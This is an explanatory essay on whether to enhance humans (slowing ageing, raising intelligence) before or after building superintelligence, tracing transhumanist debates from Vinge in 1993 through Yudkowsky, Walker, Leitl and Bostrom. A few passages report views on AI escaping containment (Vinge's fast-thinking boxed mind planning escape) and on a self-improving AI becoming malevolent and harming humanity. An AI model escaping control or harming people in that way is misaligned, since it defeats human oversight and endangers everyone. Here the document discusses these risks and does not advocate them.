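# Should People Be Made Smarter and Longer-Lived Now, or Should That Wait for Superintelligence?

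## The choice and what is at stake

Human enhancement and superintelligence are two proposed routes to minds better than today's. Enhancement means an intervention meant to raise a healthy person's abilities or lifespan. Superintelligence means a mind, usually artificial, that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since the early 1990s, transhumanists, who want to use technology to take human beings past their biological limits, have argued over which should come first. One camp wants to make people smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence, because smarter people would handle its arrival better. The other wants to first build a superintelligence that is safe for people and then let it enhance them, because it would make fewer mistakes.

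The choice looks different depending on who faces it. A 60-year-old woman may want a treatment that slows ageing. If researchers put that work aside until a superintelligence can do it, her chance of benefiting depends on the superintelligence arriving in time and being safe. A couple at an IVF clinic may have five embryos and plan to implant one. A company offers to rank the embryos by polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Choosing on that basis is called embryo selection. The couple cannot put the decision off for long, and their child will take about two decades to grow up, which matters to anyone who hopes that cleverer children will help make AI safe. A funder with a fixed sum must decide how much to give to the biology of ageing and intelligence and how much to AI safety, which is research on keeping advanced AI from doing catastrophic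 harm.

The woman wants to live longer, the couple want a child who does well, and the funder presumably wants whatever is best for the world. An argument that should persuade the funder to wait may give the woman no reason to do so.

### Terms

Cognitive enhancement means improving thinking, memory, attention or judgement. Intelligence amplification, or IA, is the larger project of reaching greater intelligence by improving human minds, biologically or by linking them to machines. Neither term has a sharp boundary. *Superintelligence*, a short essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), lists schooling, infant nutrition, cleaner air, memory drugs, genetic selection and even the spreadsheet as ways to raise human intelligence. Hardly anyone objects to schools or spreadsheets. The dispute is over drugs, brain implants, embryo selection and germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo,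 egg or sperm so that the change can pass to later generations. Treatments for ageing also blur the line between prevention and enhancement. A cardiologist would call a pill that keeps a healthy 60-year-old from developing heart disease prevention, but it is also enhancement if it works by slowing ageing as a whole.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in that essay is a little stricter than the usual one because it requires a mind that far outdoes the best human brains in every significant domain. Early transhumanists called a superintelligence designed to be good for people "Friendly AI"; later writers call it "aligned AI". Both names reflect a fear of existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential.

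### What a wait costs

About 63 million people died in 2025, or some 173,000 a day, according to United Nations data in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated). The Global Burden of Disease study, a separate project, estimates that 60.1 million people died in 2023, including 4.67 million children under five (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*).

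It is harder to say how many of these deaths ageing causes, because death certificates record heart attacks and cancers rather than ageing. Advocates of life extension cite a figure of two thirds. At the World Economic Forum in January 2009, the philosopher Julian Savulescu attributed 100,000 of 150,000 daily deaths to age-related causes. In an interview quoted in Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey described the 100,000 as deaths from causes that young adults rarely die of. Two thirds of the 2025 total would be about 42 million people a year.

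Scholarly estimates support the claim that age-related diseases cause most deaths. They don't confirm the two-thirds figure, but it is a reasonable rough estimate whose exact value depends on which diseases one counts. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to group 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most harm. One group, which includes coronary heart disease, type 2 diabetes and dementia, has a burden that rises more or less steadily with age. It accounts for most of the risk of death worldwide and just over two fifths of the total disease burden, a measure that adds years lost to early death to years lived with disability. *Measuring population ageing* (Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues, 2019) uses a different test to identify 92 age-related diseases, which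 made up 51.3% of the burden among adults in 2017. Both percentages are below two thirds partly because burden is measured in years, and a death at 80 takes away fewer years than a death at 5.

The yearly toll is best taken as an upper limit on the number of people who could die because of a year's delay. De Grey told his interviewer that every day by which he brings forward the defeat of ageing saves 100,000 lives, but that holds only if the treatment works completely and reaches everybody at once. Ashwin and colleagues calculated that eliminating every disease in their ageing group would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, taking it past 90, and would more than double the years left to a person of 70. The woman in the example would have a great deal to gain. Partial success would bring disproportionately less, since by 2050 cutting these diseases by a quarter would yield only about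 a sixth of the gain in healthy life that eliminating them would. The same researchers also point out that their grouping is statistical. It does not establish that a single ageing process underlies all these diseases, or that medicine can alter it.

### Whose good counts

Whether such a loss could ever be justified depends partly on whose good counts morally. On a person-affecting view, morality concerns how things go for particular people, usually those alive now, whereas an impersonal view counts the good of everyone who might ever live, whoever they turn out to be. Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that individual deaths stand out on the person-affecting view, while existential risk becomes the central concern on the impersonal one.

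A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose that waiting one more year to build a superintelligence lowers the chance that it kills everyone by one percentage point. Suppose also, generously, that a safe superintelligence would have prevented all 63 million deaths in that year. With 8.2 billion people alive, waiting saves 82 million lives on average and loses 63 million, so it is worthwhile even if only people alive today count. If waiting lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, it saves 41 million lives and still loses 63 million, so it is not worthwhile on a person-affecting view. It may still be well worthwhile on an impersonal view, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

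The person-affecting view therefore does not automatically favour speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper works out a far more careful version of this trade-off and mostly favours reaching superintelligence within living people's lifetimes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, aged 58 when he replied, called the push for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He sees a real prospect that AI will kill him before he is 65.

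The couple's case fits the person-affecting view badly. If they pick embryo B over embryo A because B has the higher score, they bring about one child instead of another, without making either child smarter. Had they picked A, the child from B would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Someone who cares only about effects on particular people can still value the selection for what it does for the parents, or for what the child later does for others, but not as a benefit to the child. Editing an embryo can benefit the child, at least if the embryo grows into the same person it would have become without the edit.

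### What an IQ point measures

Much of the argument about making people smarter uses IQ points, which show how a person scores relative to others of the same age. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, about one in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

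An IQ point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation, so it describes where someone ranks relative to other people rather than a fixed amount of thinking power. Because the scale has no true zero, a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The ten points from 130 to 140 also may not reflect the same difference in ability as the ten from 100 to 110. A claim that some technique will produce people with an IQ of 200 is especially hard to interpret, since there is practically no one at that level to compare them with.

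A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If everybody's score rose by 5 points, the share above 145 would go from about one in 740 to about one in 260, though these figures are approximate because real scores fit the bell curve less well at the extremes. This is why a gain that would barely show in one child interests people who think that a few exceptional scientists do most of the important work.

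IQ scores predict school results and, less strongly, performance at work. They do not measure knowledge, honesty, patience or the ability to recognize a bad plan. When Bostrom wrote in 2009 about raising intelligence, he explicitly included creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-smarts. The difference between IQ and this broader sense of intelligence matters more here than in most discussions of IQ, because people who are quick and inventive but incautious might build a dangerous AI sooner.

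### Three questions that run together

People debating this often mix up three questions: which technology will come first, which should come first, and whether anyone may keep enhancement from people in the meantime. The first is about forecasting, the second about strategy and ethics, and the third about what people may do to each other.

Work on enhancement can be worthwhile even if AI is moving faster than biology, though people often infer that it is pointless. The inference holds for a funder who only wants to influence how superintelligence arrives and is sure of the dates, but a woman of 60 would want a treatment in five years even if superintelligence were due in fifteen. The dates also depend partly on the decision, because money and law can speed up one technology or slow the other. And they are uncertain. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom thought human-level AI might take a couple of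 decades, many decades or centuries, and said that nobody was in a position to know which.

Even if it would be wiser for humanity to solve AI first, it takes a further argument to show that a government may stop a couple from using a test they can pay for. People are normally free to do things that are not the best use of the world's resources.

The case for keeping enhancement from people also depends on whether that means banning it, refusing to fund it, or advising people to wait. A ban stops even those who would pay for enhancement and accept the risk themselves, so its defenders need to point to a serious harm, to the resulting child or to other people, and show that milder rules would not prevent that harm. A refusal to fund leaves people free to buy enhancement, and since funders must turn down most of what they could pay for, they ordinarily need only show that the money does more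 good elsewhere. But the refusal may still keep people from getting enhancement, because the right to buy a drug is worth little if nobody paid for the trials. Advice to wait takes away neither liberty nor money, but it can do harm if it is wrong. An adviser who tells a 60-year-old to wait for superintelligence owes her an honest estimate of how likely she is to be alive when it comes and how likely it is to go well.

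### Four positions

Someone who argues for enhancing people before building superintelligence has to show that enhancement can produce a large enough gain soon enough, that smarter people would make AI safer and not just speed up its development, and that the world can hold AI back while those people grow up. The last condition is demanding, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, openly accept it. According to Bostrom, they want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date, and suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to help the world through the eventual transition.

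Putting AI first avoids the wait for a new generation, but its defenders must show that people of present ability can make a superintelligence safe, and that it would then deliver the longer lives and better minds that people had gone without. If they also want enhancement research to wait, they must explain how the delay would help AI safety, since a biologist who stops studying ageing does not automatically become a competent AI safety researcher.

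People could also pursue human enhancement and superintelligence at the same time. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that ways of improving human intelligence "ought to be vigorously pursued". He expected that machines might eventually overtake biological brains, but he did not recommend building a superintelligence and left open whether the results would be good or bad. Doing both is the natural choice if the two efforts draw on different people and money. The case for it weakens to the extent that they compete for the same donors, or that researchers, enhanced or not, advance AI faster than anyone learns to control it.

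The remaining option is to do neither, because both are too dangerous or wrong. Its supporters can point out that life expectancy rose from 58 years in 1973 to more than 73 in 2023, according to the figures Ashwin and colleagues use, without superintelligence and without anyone slowing ageing. They have to show that ordinary medicine and schooling can keep delivering worthwhile gains, that the deaths a bolder course might have prevented are an acceptable consequence, and that they could stop two technologies many people want.

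The answer can be different for longer lives than for greater intelligence. Slowing ageing has little direct effect on whether a superintelligence turns out well, so a person can think that AI should come before any attempt to raise intelligence and still want ageing research to go at full speed. By contrast, the case for making people smarter first depends mostly on what those people would then do about AI.

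## 1993 to 2002: early transhumanists choose between better humans and AI

In March 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would create minds greater than their own within thirty years. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) listed four ways this might happen. Researchers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent, or a large computer network might "wake up" along with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human mind. The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. From that trend, Vinge inferred that greater-than-human minds would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called this event the Singularity. In the debates that followed, the word meant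 the point at which people create minds smarter than their own and those minds begin to drive progress.

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was probably much easier to achieve than pure AI, because it starts with a brain that already works and only has to add to it, whereas an AI researcher would have to work out what a human mind is and then build a machine that does everything a mind does. By amplification he meant mostly computers and networks rather than drugs or genes. He said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. For some years such teams did play better than either partner alone, but programs have since become so strong that the human adds little, which suggests that an early lead for amplified people may not last.

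Vinge's bolder proposals might work only if begun before birth, a difficulty that came up again throughout the next decade. Even a slow link into the brain, at 100 bits per second, would help stroke patients who can otherwise only choose from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would need to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely, and giving an adult brain a new high-speed channel looked far harder. It might work if the electrodes were already there while the brain was forming, so Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos. People enhanced that early could not consent, and everyone else would have to wait for them to grow up.

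Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also the safer route, but admitted that he could not. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans evolved among deadly rivals, a mind designed from scratch might be more benign than an enlarged human one. He did not think governments could avoid the problem with a ban, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. He also did not expect anyone to keep a superhuman machine locked up, since a mind that thinks a million times faster than its captors would have years of its own time to plan an escape. He wanted researchers to take amplification seriously alongside AI.

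### Algernon's Law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a ban on advanced AI, at first wanted to reach the Singularity quickly. In his post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled finding the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced two web pages. In *Staring into the Singularity*, he argued that people cannot understand beings smarter than themselves, and he offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

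Yudkowsky was not worried about what would follow. That December he wrote that if human lives have an objective meaning, superintelligences will know it, act ethically and leave people unharmed, and that if lives have no such meaning, what becomes of people does not matter ethically. He also thought programmers should not build rules of conduct into an AI, because the rules might backfire. Anyone who believes these things has little safety reason to prefer improved humans to machines, so the choice depends on which can arrive sooner.

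The other page, *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), was about improving people. Its title comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation briefly makes a mouse and then a man brilliant. The law is that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. By 1999 Yudkowsky had narrowed it to simple enhancements that greatly raise intelligence.

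The argument is that simple mutations recur over evolutionary time, so if one made people much cleverer without harming survival or reproduction, natural selection would have spread it to everyone by now. Nobody has such a mutation, so a simple change that makes people much cleverer probably has a drawback.

But people may not mind a drawback that evolution would select against, and Yudkowsky used the law mainly to look for ways around it. An engineer could combine several changes that are harmful separately but make up for one another, which evolution would need aeons to assemble. A person might also accept being worse at some things in order to be far better at one. Yudkowsky's main proposal relied on this kind of trade. A surgeon would implant a device that keeps one emotion, such as frustration, active. Yudkowsky believed that each emotion calls up particular mental abilities, so the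 brain would give more of its neurons to those abilities and fewer to others. He wanted a year of tests on chimpanzees and then operations on children, with informed consent from the children rather than their parents. He did not explain how a young child could give it. His chief evidence that such "Specialists" could exist was his own unusual mixture of strengths and weaknesses, which is very little to justify risking surgery on a healthy child.

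He also had an idea for adults. People are good at finding arguments for what they already want to believe, and he suspected that this habit depends on identifiable parts of the brain. If so, engineers might give people an indicator that lights up when they are deceiving themselves, or even a switch to turn the habit off. He thought this would raise intelligence as much as all his other suggestions combined. It would be reversible, and no one would have to wait for a child to grow up.

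Twelve years later Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the same reasoning into a test for any proposed enhancement. They ask why, if a change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. A proposal can pass if conditions have changed since the trait evolved, so that an old compromise no longer makes sense. It can also pass if people want something that natural selection does not favour, since few of them live to have as many descendants as possible, or if doctors have tools and materials that were not available to evolution. Doctors do not need to be better engineers than evolution in any of these cases.

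Bostrom and Sandberg's best example is brain size. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. That was a heavy demand on ancestors who often went hungry. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. In rich countries food is now plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, so a treatment that slightly increased brain growth in the womb might have been harmful on the African savannah but beneficial today. Bostrom and Sandberg are less sure about drugs that let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does.

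An enhancement that passes the test is only plausible, and the gain may still be small. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability. Even if larger brains caused all of that correlation, making a child's brain one standard deviation larger would raise ability by only about a third of a standard deviation, or 5 IQ points.

Yudkowsky would not have disagreed with this. In June 2002 he told a fellow list member to treat the law "not as a cause for despair" but as a filter. Science-fiction writers tended to treat enhancement as flipping a few switches in the brain, and the law rules out such ideas but not cleverer ones. It gives a reason to expect enhancement to be difficult and take a long time, but no reason to think it is wrong. In a later version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe suggest that people often confuse the two,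 and that the feeling that it is arrogant to improve on nature may really be a sound practical sense that tampering with a system one barely understands usually goes badly.

### Outracing nanotechnology

By 1998 Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to come from AI. That September he called intelligence enhancement a "Slow Horizon", because clever people have to invent a better technique and doctors then have to apply it to other people, who invent the next one. The surgical methods he proposed needed years of preparation and would work properly only if they began in infancy. An AI that could rewrite its own program would not have to wait for people. If each revision took a day, it could complete more than 5,000 in the 15 years one generation of children needs to grow up.

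Yudkowsky still saw a use for enhancement. He thought a few Specialists might write the last lines of the AI's code. Later that year, he wrote that if AI proved too hard to build quickly, he would fall back on a series of increasingly sophisticated enhancements, ending in brain surgery.

Some members of the mailing list wanted the opposite order. In the summer of 1999, one who signed himself den Otter argued that uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, should come before AI. He proposed to test it on animals and then on people who did not grasp how powerful it could make them. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could find such people without grabbing them off the street, and that the first volunteers would be risking suicide. In August he added that den Otter was welcome to work on uploading but had no business slowing down everyone else so that it could come first.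 He applied this rule to himself, saying that he did nothing to stop nanotechnology even though he believed it was going to blow up the world. Another member distrusted leading AI researchers because they did not seem to have humanity's interests at heart. Yudkowsky asked to be included among those to distrust, since he had openly declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a detailed plan with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and becomes more intelligent by repeatedly redesigning itself. Yudkowsky hoped volunteers and a new AI industry would share the work, and guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start.

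To decide what to work on, he estimated when each technology would arrive in "current rate, no Singularity" time, meaning that progress continued at its existing pace and none of the other technologies on the list were yet in use. For AI, he assumed that programmers would not have computers built by nanotechnology, and for uploading, that nobody could use nanotechnology to scan a brain. He used the dates to compare how far off each technology seemed in 2000 and to see which might overtake another, and with how much help, rather than to predict a single future.

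| Technology | Yudkowsky's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule | 2010 or earlier | Nobody has the general-purpose kind he meant |
| Adults re-engineered to think more rationally | 2015 | None |
| AI | 2020 | AI systems do much skilled programming and mathematics but do not outdo people at nearly everything |
| Brain-computer aids that raise intelligence | 2020 | Implants help some paralysed people communicate; none makes a healthy user more intelligent |
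| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 | No known cases |
| Uploading | 2040 | Nobody has uploaded a person |

Nanotechnology comes first in the table, and Yudkowsky thought it would probably destroy the world. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized the idea of machines that assemble almost anything from individual molecules. Yudkowsky expected armed forces to race to turn such machines into weapons and use them for blackmail or attack. He thought the great powers had avoided nuclear war partly because of features of nuclear weapons that nanoweapons would lack, and he saw a real chance that a war fought with nanoweapons would kill everyone. He thought only a mind much greater than a human one was likely to prevent such a war, so someone had to create that mind before the weapons arrived.

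AI looked to Yudkowsky like the only candidate that could win this race. At the existing pace it would arrive ten years after nanotechnology, but money and volunteers could speed up programming fairly easily. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology, and the tools it needed were much harder to speed up. People modified in childhood were twenty years behind. Adults re-engineered for rationality were only five years behind, closer than AI, but Yudkowsky did not expect them to be superintelligent. At most, he hoped that in desperate circumstances a government might hand its nanotechnology over to them because they were unusually hard to corrupt, and he thought there was little chance of that. He also considered using nanotechnology to boost a human brain in an emergency. But devices that work safely inside a brain are harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so he expected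 the weapons to come first.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers would have preferred an uploaded human to an AI for safety, because they thought a mind that began as human was more likely to be kind. Yudkowsky doubted that a mature mind's origin makes much difference. Even if it did, he argued, people who sabotaged AI to give uploading a better chance would delay both and make a nanotechnological war more likely. With extinction so close, he wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky" about the kind of Singularity.

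His case was weaker than its list of dates suggests. He had first given nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint, and had since moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. That range extended to the year in which he expected AI. He also admitted that he could not picture how nanotechnology would lead to war, and that he had never done the calculation of probabilities and values that his method called for. He thought rough comparisons were enough if small changes in the estimates would not change the conclusion. But this conclusion could easily have changed, because a ten-year delay in nanotechnology would have removed the emergency.

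The dates up to 2020 are a fair test of his forecasts, since no technology on the list came early enough to speed up the others. He was badly wrong about nanotechnology, which was more than ten years late, and too hopeful about re-engineered adults and brain-computer aids. A recent post about *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a call for work on human enhancement, still lists brain interfaces and genetic methods among the research areas the round might fund. AI was not finished by 2020, but it has come far closer to what he described than anything else on the list.

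Yudkowsky was therefore right that AI would advance faster than people could be improved, but wrong about the danger that made him want to hurry it. Without nanotechnological war, the case for finishing a seed AI by 2010 loses its urgency. If AI is itself the main danger, as he later believed, the same table could even support the opposite plan of accelerating technologies that might arrive before AI. The only form of enhancement he dated before 2020 was the one for making adults more rational.

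The plan was out of date within months. Supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, and Yudkowsky soon decided that a small private team might succeed without a whole industry, though the institute kept its focus on AI.

### November 2001: the Extropians argue about genes

In April 2001 Yudkowsky dismissed genetics as "too slow to have any impact", and said that well-informed transhumanists hardly mentioned it. That November the philosopher Mark Walker said this was a mistake on the Extropians list, where many early transhumanists argued. Most of the exchange that followed took place within a day and a half.

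In a newspaper article about the chimpanzee genome, a reporter suggested that comparing chimpanzee and human genes might show which ones make people intelligent, and that scientists might then alter them in future generations. In a reply of 29 November 2001, Walker proposed the more direct approach of adjusting homeobox genes, which control how an embryo's body takes shape. Some control the growth of particular parts of the brain. Researchers had made frog embryos grow a larger midbrain and forebrain by inserting RNA from one of these genes. Another affects much of the neocortex, the part of the brain that matters most for reasoning. Walker thought that adjusting the right gene might produce more intelligent and perhaps wiser people, and that the work could start "right after lunch" if governments backed it as they had backed the Moon landings.

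Walker was not against AI, but he pointed out that creating one might turn out to be impossible, so transhumanists should not put "all our posthuman eggs in one basket". He also thought that genetically improving people was easier to explain to the public than superintelligent AI, because newcomers would have to accept only that superintelligence is possible, not also that a machine can think.

The claim about available technology had some basis. In May 2001 the BBC had reported the birth of babies with altered DNA, and in July Anders Sandberg had told the list that the scientists responsible called it the first germline genetic engineering of human beings. However, the doctors had altered mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes outside the cell nucleus, and they had not done so to raise intelligence.

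The Australian writer Damien Broderick answered Walker the same day in *Gene-engineer superhumans?* (Broderick 2001). He pointed out that the engineered children would need 15 to 25 years to mature, possibly longer than ordinary children, so superhuman AI would probably arrive sooner. He thought the harm to the children was a bigger problem. The first few dozen or even few hundred attempts would probably go wrong, and the experimenters would be "producing unpredictably deformed humans as probes". He called this a Kantian objection, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means to an end. He wrote that it would be morally preferable to wait until computers could model how a genetic change affects the whole body. He expected some governments to go ahead anyway, but did not consider that a reason to join them.

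Two hours later, Yudkowsky (2001) flatly denied in *Intelligence enhancement* that the technology existed. He said that geneticists could alter DNA only in the sense that programmers can alter ones and zeros, and that the hard part in both cases is knowing what to write. A programmer can test a change quickly, but a genetic engineer would have to wait 14 years to see the result of each attempt, and the attempt would be illegal.

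Yudkowsky suggested linking adult brains instead. Surgeons would implant grids of electrodes in two volunteers' brains and synchronize the grids, on the chance that each brain would learn to read the other's signals. If the pair was not much smarter than an ordinary person, the experimenters could move up to groups of 64. The idea depended on an unproven theory by the neuroscientist William Calvin about how the brain represents information, and on electrodes that could write to the brain as well as read from it. Yudkowsky admitted the procedure would be illegal but thought it was not immoral, because adults can volunteer.

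Walker replied to Broderick that evening. He accepted that the children would mature slowly, and cited evidence that primates with larger brains have longer childhoods. He said he would begin "after lunch" with rats and pigs, and then perhaps pygmy chimpanzees (bonobos). He thought the work might be for nothing if AI came soon, but he wanted a back-up in case AI took too long. He agreed that it would be better to change people who are already alive, because that would avoid the problem of consent.

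Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute thought that AI was the neglected field, not biotechnology as Walker believed. On 30 November he objected that biotechnology already received millions or billions of dollars and "Real AI" none. Walker explained that he was asking transhumanists for some of their thought, not their money. Two days later Atkins denied that funding for face recognition or machine translation counted as funding for real AI, because such programs merely used old tools like neural networks and brought nobody closer to a thinking machine. This was a serious misjudgement, because today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and much of the progress behind them came from work on recognizing images and translating text.

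In his last reply, to Yudkowsky, Walker argued that the proposed changes were not arbitrary, because scientists already knew which genes control the size of which parts of the brain. They did not know what enlarging a part would do, and the experiments could show this. For example, one could enlarge a bonobo's neocortex by 50% and test whether its intelligence rises. He thought each trial would take about 3 to 5 years instead of 14. He repeated that genetic engineering was a back-up for AI and not a rival. Walker continued to defend such experiments, and in a later essay he still maintained that scientists had the technology to attempt them.

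Animal trials would shorten the wait, but it could still last decades. If researchers had started in 2001 and needed five four-year rounds of experiments with bonobos, then one generation of children who took 14 years to mature, they would have had their first results in people in about 2035. With only one round of animal trials, they could have had them by 2019, but at a much greater risk to the children. Even a successful trial would not prove much about people, since researchers may not be able to learn how a larger neocortex affects language or judgement from a bonobo that solves puzzles faster. The trials would also move much of the harm from children to apes, which Walker did not discuss.

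Algernon's Law would have been useful in the exchange. Walker proposed changing one gene to make a larger brain, a simple improvement that evolution could easily have tried, so by that law it probably has a drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg's work seven years later on modern food and safer births is a partial answer, because both reduce the drawbacks of a larger brain. But they had only moderate extra growth in mind. A 50% increase is very different, and one of its drawbacks would be the longer childhood that Walker conceded.

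### Speed, consent and danger

If an engineered baby could become an adult overnight, Yudkowsky's complaint about the 14-year test cycle would no longer apply, and neither would Broderick's remark that AI was likely to arrive sooner. Broderick's concern for the deformed children would be just as strong. Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knew which changes to make would also remain, but it concerns whether the plan would work, not whether anyone may try it.

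Yudkowsky does not seem to have had any moral objection to making children more intelligent. When list members worried that the rich would buy intelligence for their children, he welcomed the prospect, because intelligent people had always struggled to get money for their good causes and this would bring wealth to their side. He opposed Walker's plan because he thought it would be too slow to matter.

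Broderick's argument for waiting is moral, but how much people would lose by waiting depends on how soon computers can predict the effects of genetic changes. He assumed they would do so within a reasonable time. If it takes ten years, parents lose little, but if it takes a century, nobody alive today will have an enhanced child by this method. Better models would also reduce the risk to the first children without removing it, so somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. His objection does not apply to adults who volunteer for implants, and animal trials weaken it to the extent that they show what would happen in people.

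In these messages Broderick and Yudkowsky said that an AI would be faster, or that it would not require experiments on children. Neither claimed that it would be safer than improved people. Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, thought they had left out the main danger.

Leitl preferred enhancement, although in 1999 he had predicted that serious enhancement would be "very very hard" and AI comparatively easy, at least for researchers who evolved it instead of writing it by hand. By May 2001 he had a reason to fear that AI would arrive suddenly. Hardware was improving much faster than the software written for it, which left more and more computing power unused, and an AI that learned to use it might advance explosively. Both he and Yudkowsky thought AI would probably come first. This alarmed Leitl, but Yudkowsky saw it as a reason to build AI.

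On 6 March 2002 Leitl argued that an AI cannot be both powerful and docile. A powerful mind has to adapt to others that are adapting to it, which makes it unpredictable, so "if you've built a powerful AI, you've built a dangerous one". The next day he added that he did not oppose AI as such and thought it was inevitable in the long run. He opposed attempts to build a self-improving seed AI while people were extremely vulnerable. Human beings think slowly compared with machines, nearly all live on one planet, and depend on its ecosystem to survive. An AI that harmed that ecosystem, on purpose or not, could kill them all. Leitl wanted people to become less vulnerable first, and he saw enhancement as one way to do that.

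Walker wanted improved people in case AI failed, but Leitl wanted them as protection in case it succeeded, which makes timing a much greater problem for Leitl. If AI is comparatively easy and enhancement very hard, the protection will arrive after the danger unless someone holds AI back, and Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any attempt to do so. Leitl's objection can justify deciding not to build a seed AI oneself, but it does not show how to stop everyone else from building one.

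In June of that year, Leitl told Yudkowsky that any seed AI that took off would by default become a "Blight", the malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels, and that its makers would be responsible. Yudkowsky disputed that this was the default outcome. He also denied that an AI must reflect its particular maker, and wrote that part of the problem was to build one that would turn out the same whichever competent group made it. In 1996 he had relied on superintelligences to become ethical by themselves, but he no longer did, and in a 2008 chapter he would treat their motives as the central problem.

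## 2001 to 2009: is it wrong to withhold enhancement?

While the mailing lists argued about which technology would come first, philosophers took up the question of whether anyone may keep enhancement from people in the meantime. The case against delay rests on three premises:

1. People lose something valuable when they die, or stay less able, although they could have had longer lives or better minds.
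2. Enhancement could prevent some of these losses, and it will prevent more of them if work starts early and nobody obstructs it.
3. Nothing about enhancement is bad enough to outweigh the losses.

If all three are true, people have a strong reason to hurry. It does not yet follow that delaying enhancement wrongs anyone, because the world can be worse than it might have been without anyone having grounds to complain.

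### The dragon and the king

Bostrom (2005), in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, defended the first two premises with a story. A dragon demands people to eat, 10,000 a day at first and eventually 100,000. The king sends only the old, who in this world are as healthy as the young, and builds a railway to carry them to the dragon's mountain. Feeding the dragon takes up a seventh of the economy, the share that the United States then spent on healthcare. When engineers find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, their petition gets lost while the king is away fighting a tiger that killed one farmer. He backs them only after a public hearing at which a small boy cries that he wants his granny back. Twelve years later their missile kills the dragon, and the king asks in despair why they did not start five or ten years sooner, which at 100,000 deaths a day would have saved up to 365 million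 people.

Bostrom argued that the people in the story had compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon, and that because ageing is like the dragon in every way that matters morally, real people have compelling reasons to get rid of ageing. He wanted more healthy years and saw no point in extra years of sickness. He wrote that if a cure took 25 years instead of 24, more people than live in Canada would die as a result, at about 70 a minute.

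The engineers in the fable know that their material works and can say the job will take twelve to twenty years. Bostrom admitted that scientists had not agreed on how to halt ageing, how long it would take, or even whether it is possible. An earlier start might therefore bring the cure forward by much less than the fable suggests, especially if the crucial tools have to come from other fields. The fable also makes the king guiltier than any real government, because his officials round people up and put them on the train, whereas no government causes ageing.

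Even the king accepts some delay. A week before the launch date, the chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready. Firing at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years, and some 146 million more people would die. He orders another round of checks. On those numbers, he is right to wait if the checks lower the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. People who want to delay a superintelligence until it is safe reason the same way, so they can accept the moral of the fable without giving up their position. But they need to show that the delay makes a disaster less likely.

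### The reversal test

Some people who would welcome longer lives still doubt that greater intelligence would make the world better. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that much of this doubt comes from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things already are. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among them, 60% of those used to reliable service and 58% of those used to cheaper, less reliable service chose to keep what they had. Only 6% of each group wanted the other group's service.

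The reversal test is for people who think that raising some quantity, such as average intelligence, would be bad overall. The test is to ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they must believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Very few levels can be better than those on both sides, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were among them. Anyone who believes it is should therefore explain why, and if they can't, bias is a likely source of the belief.

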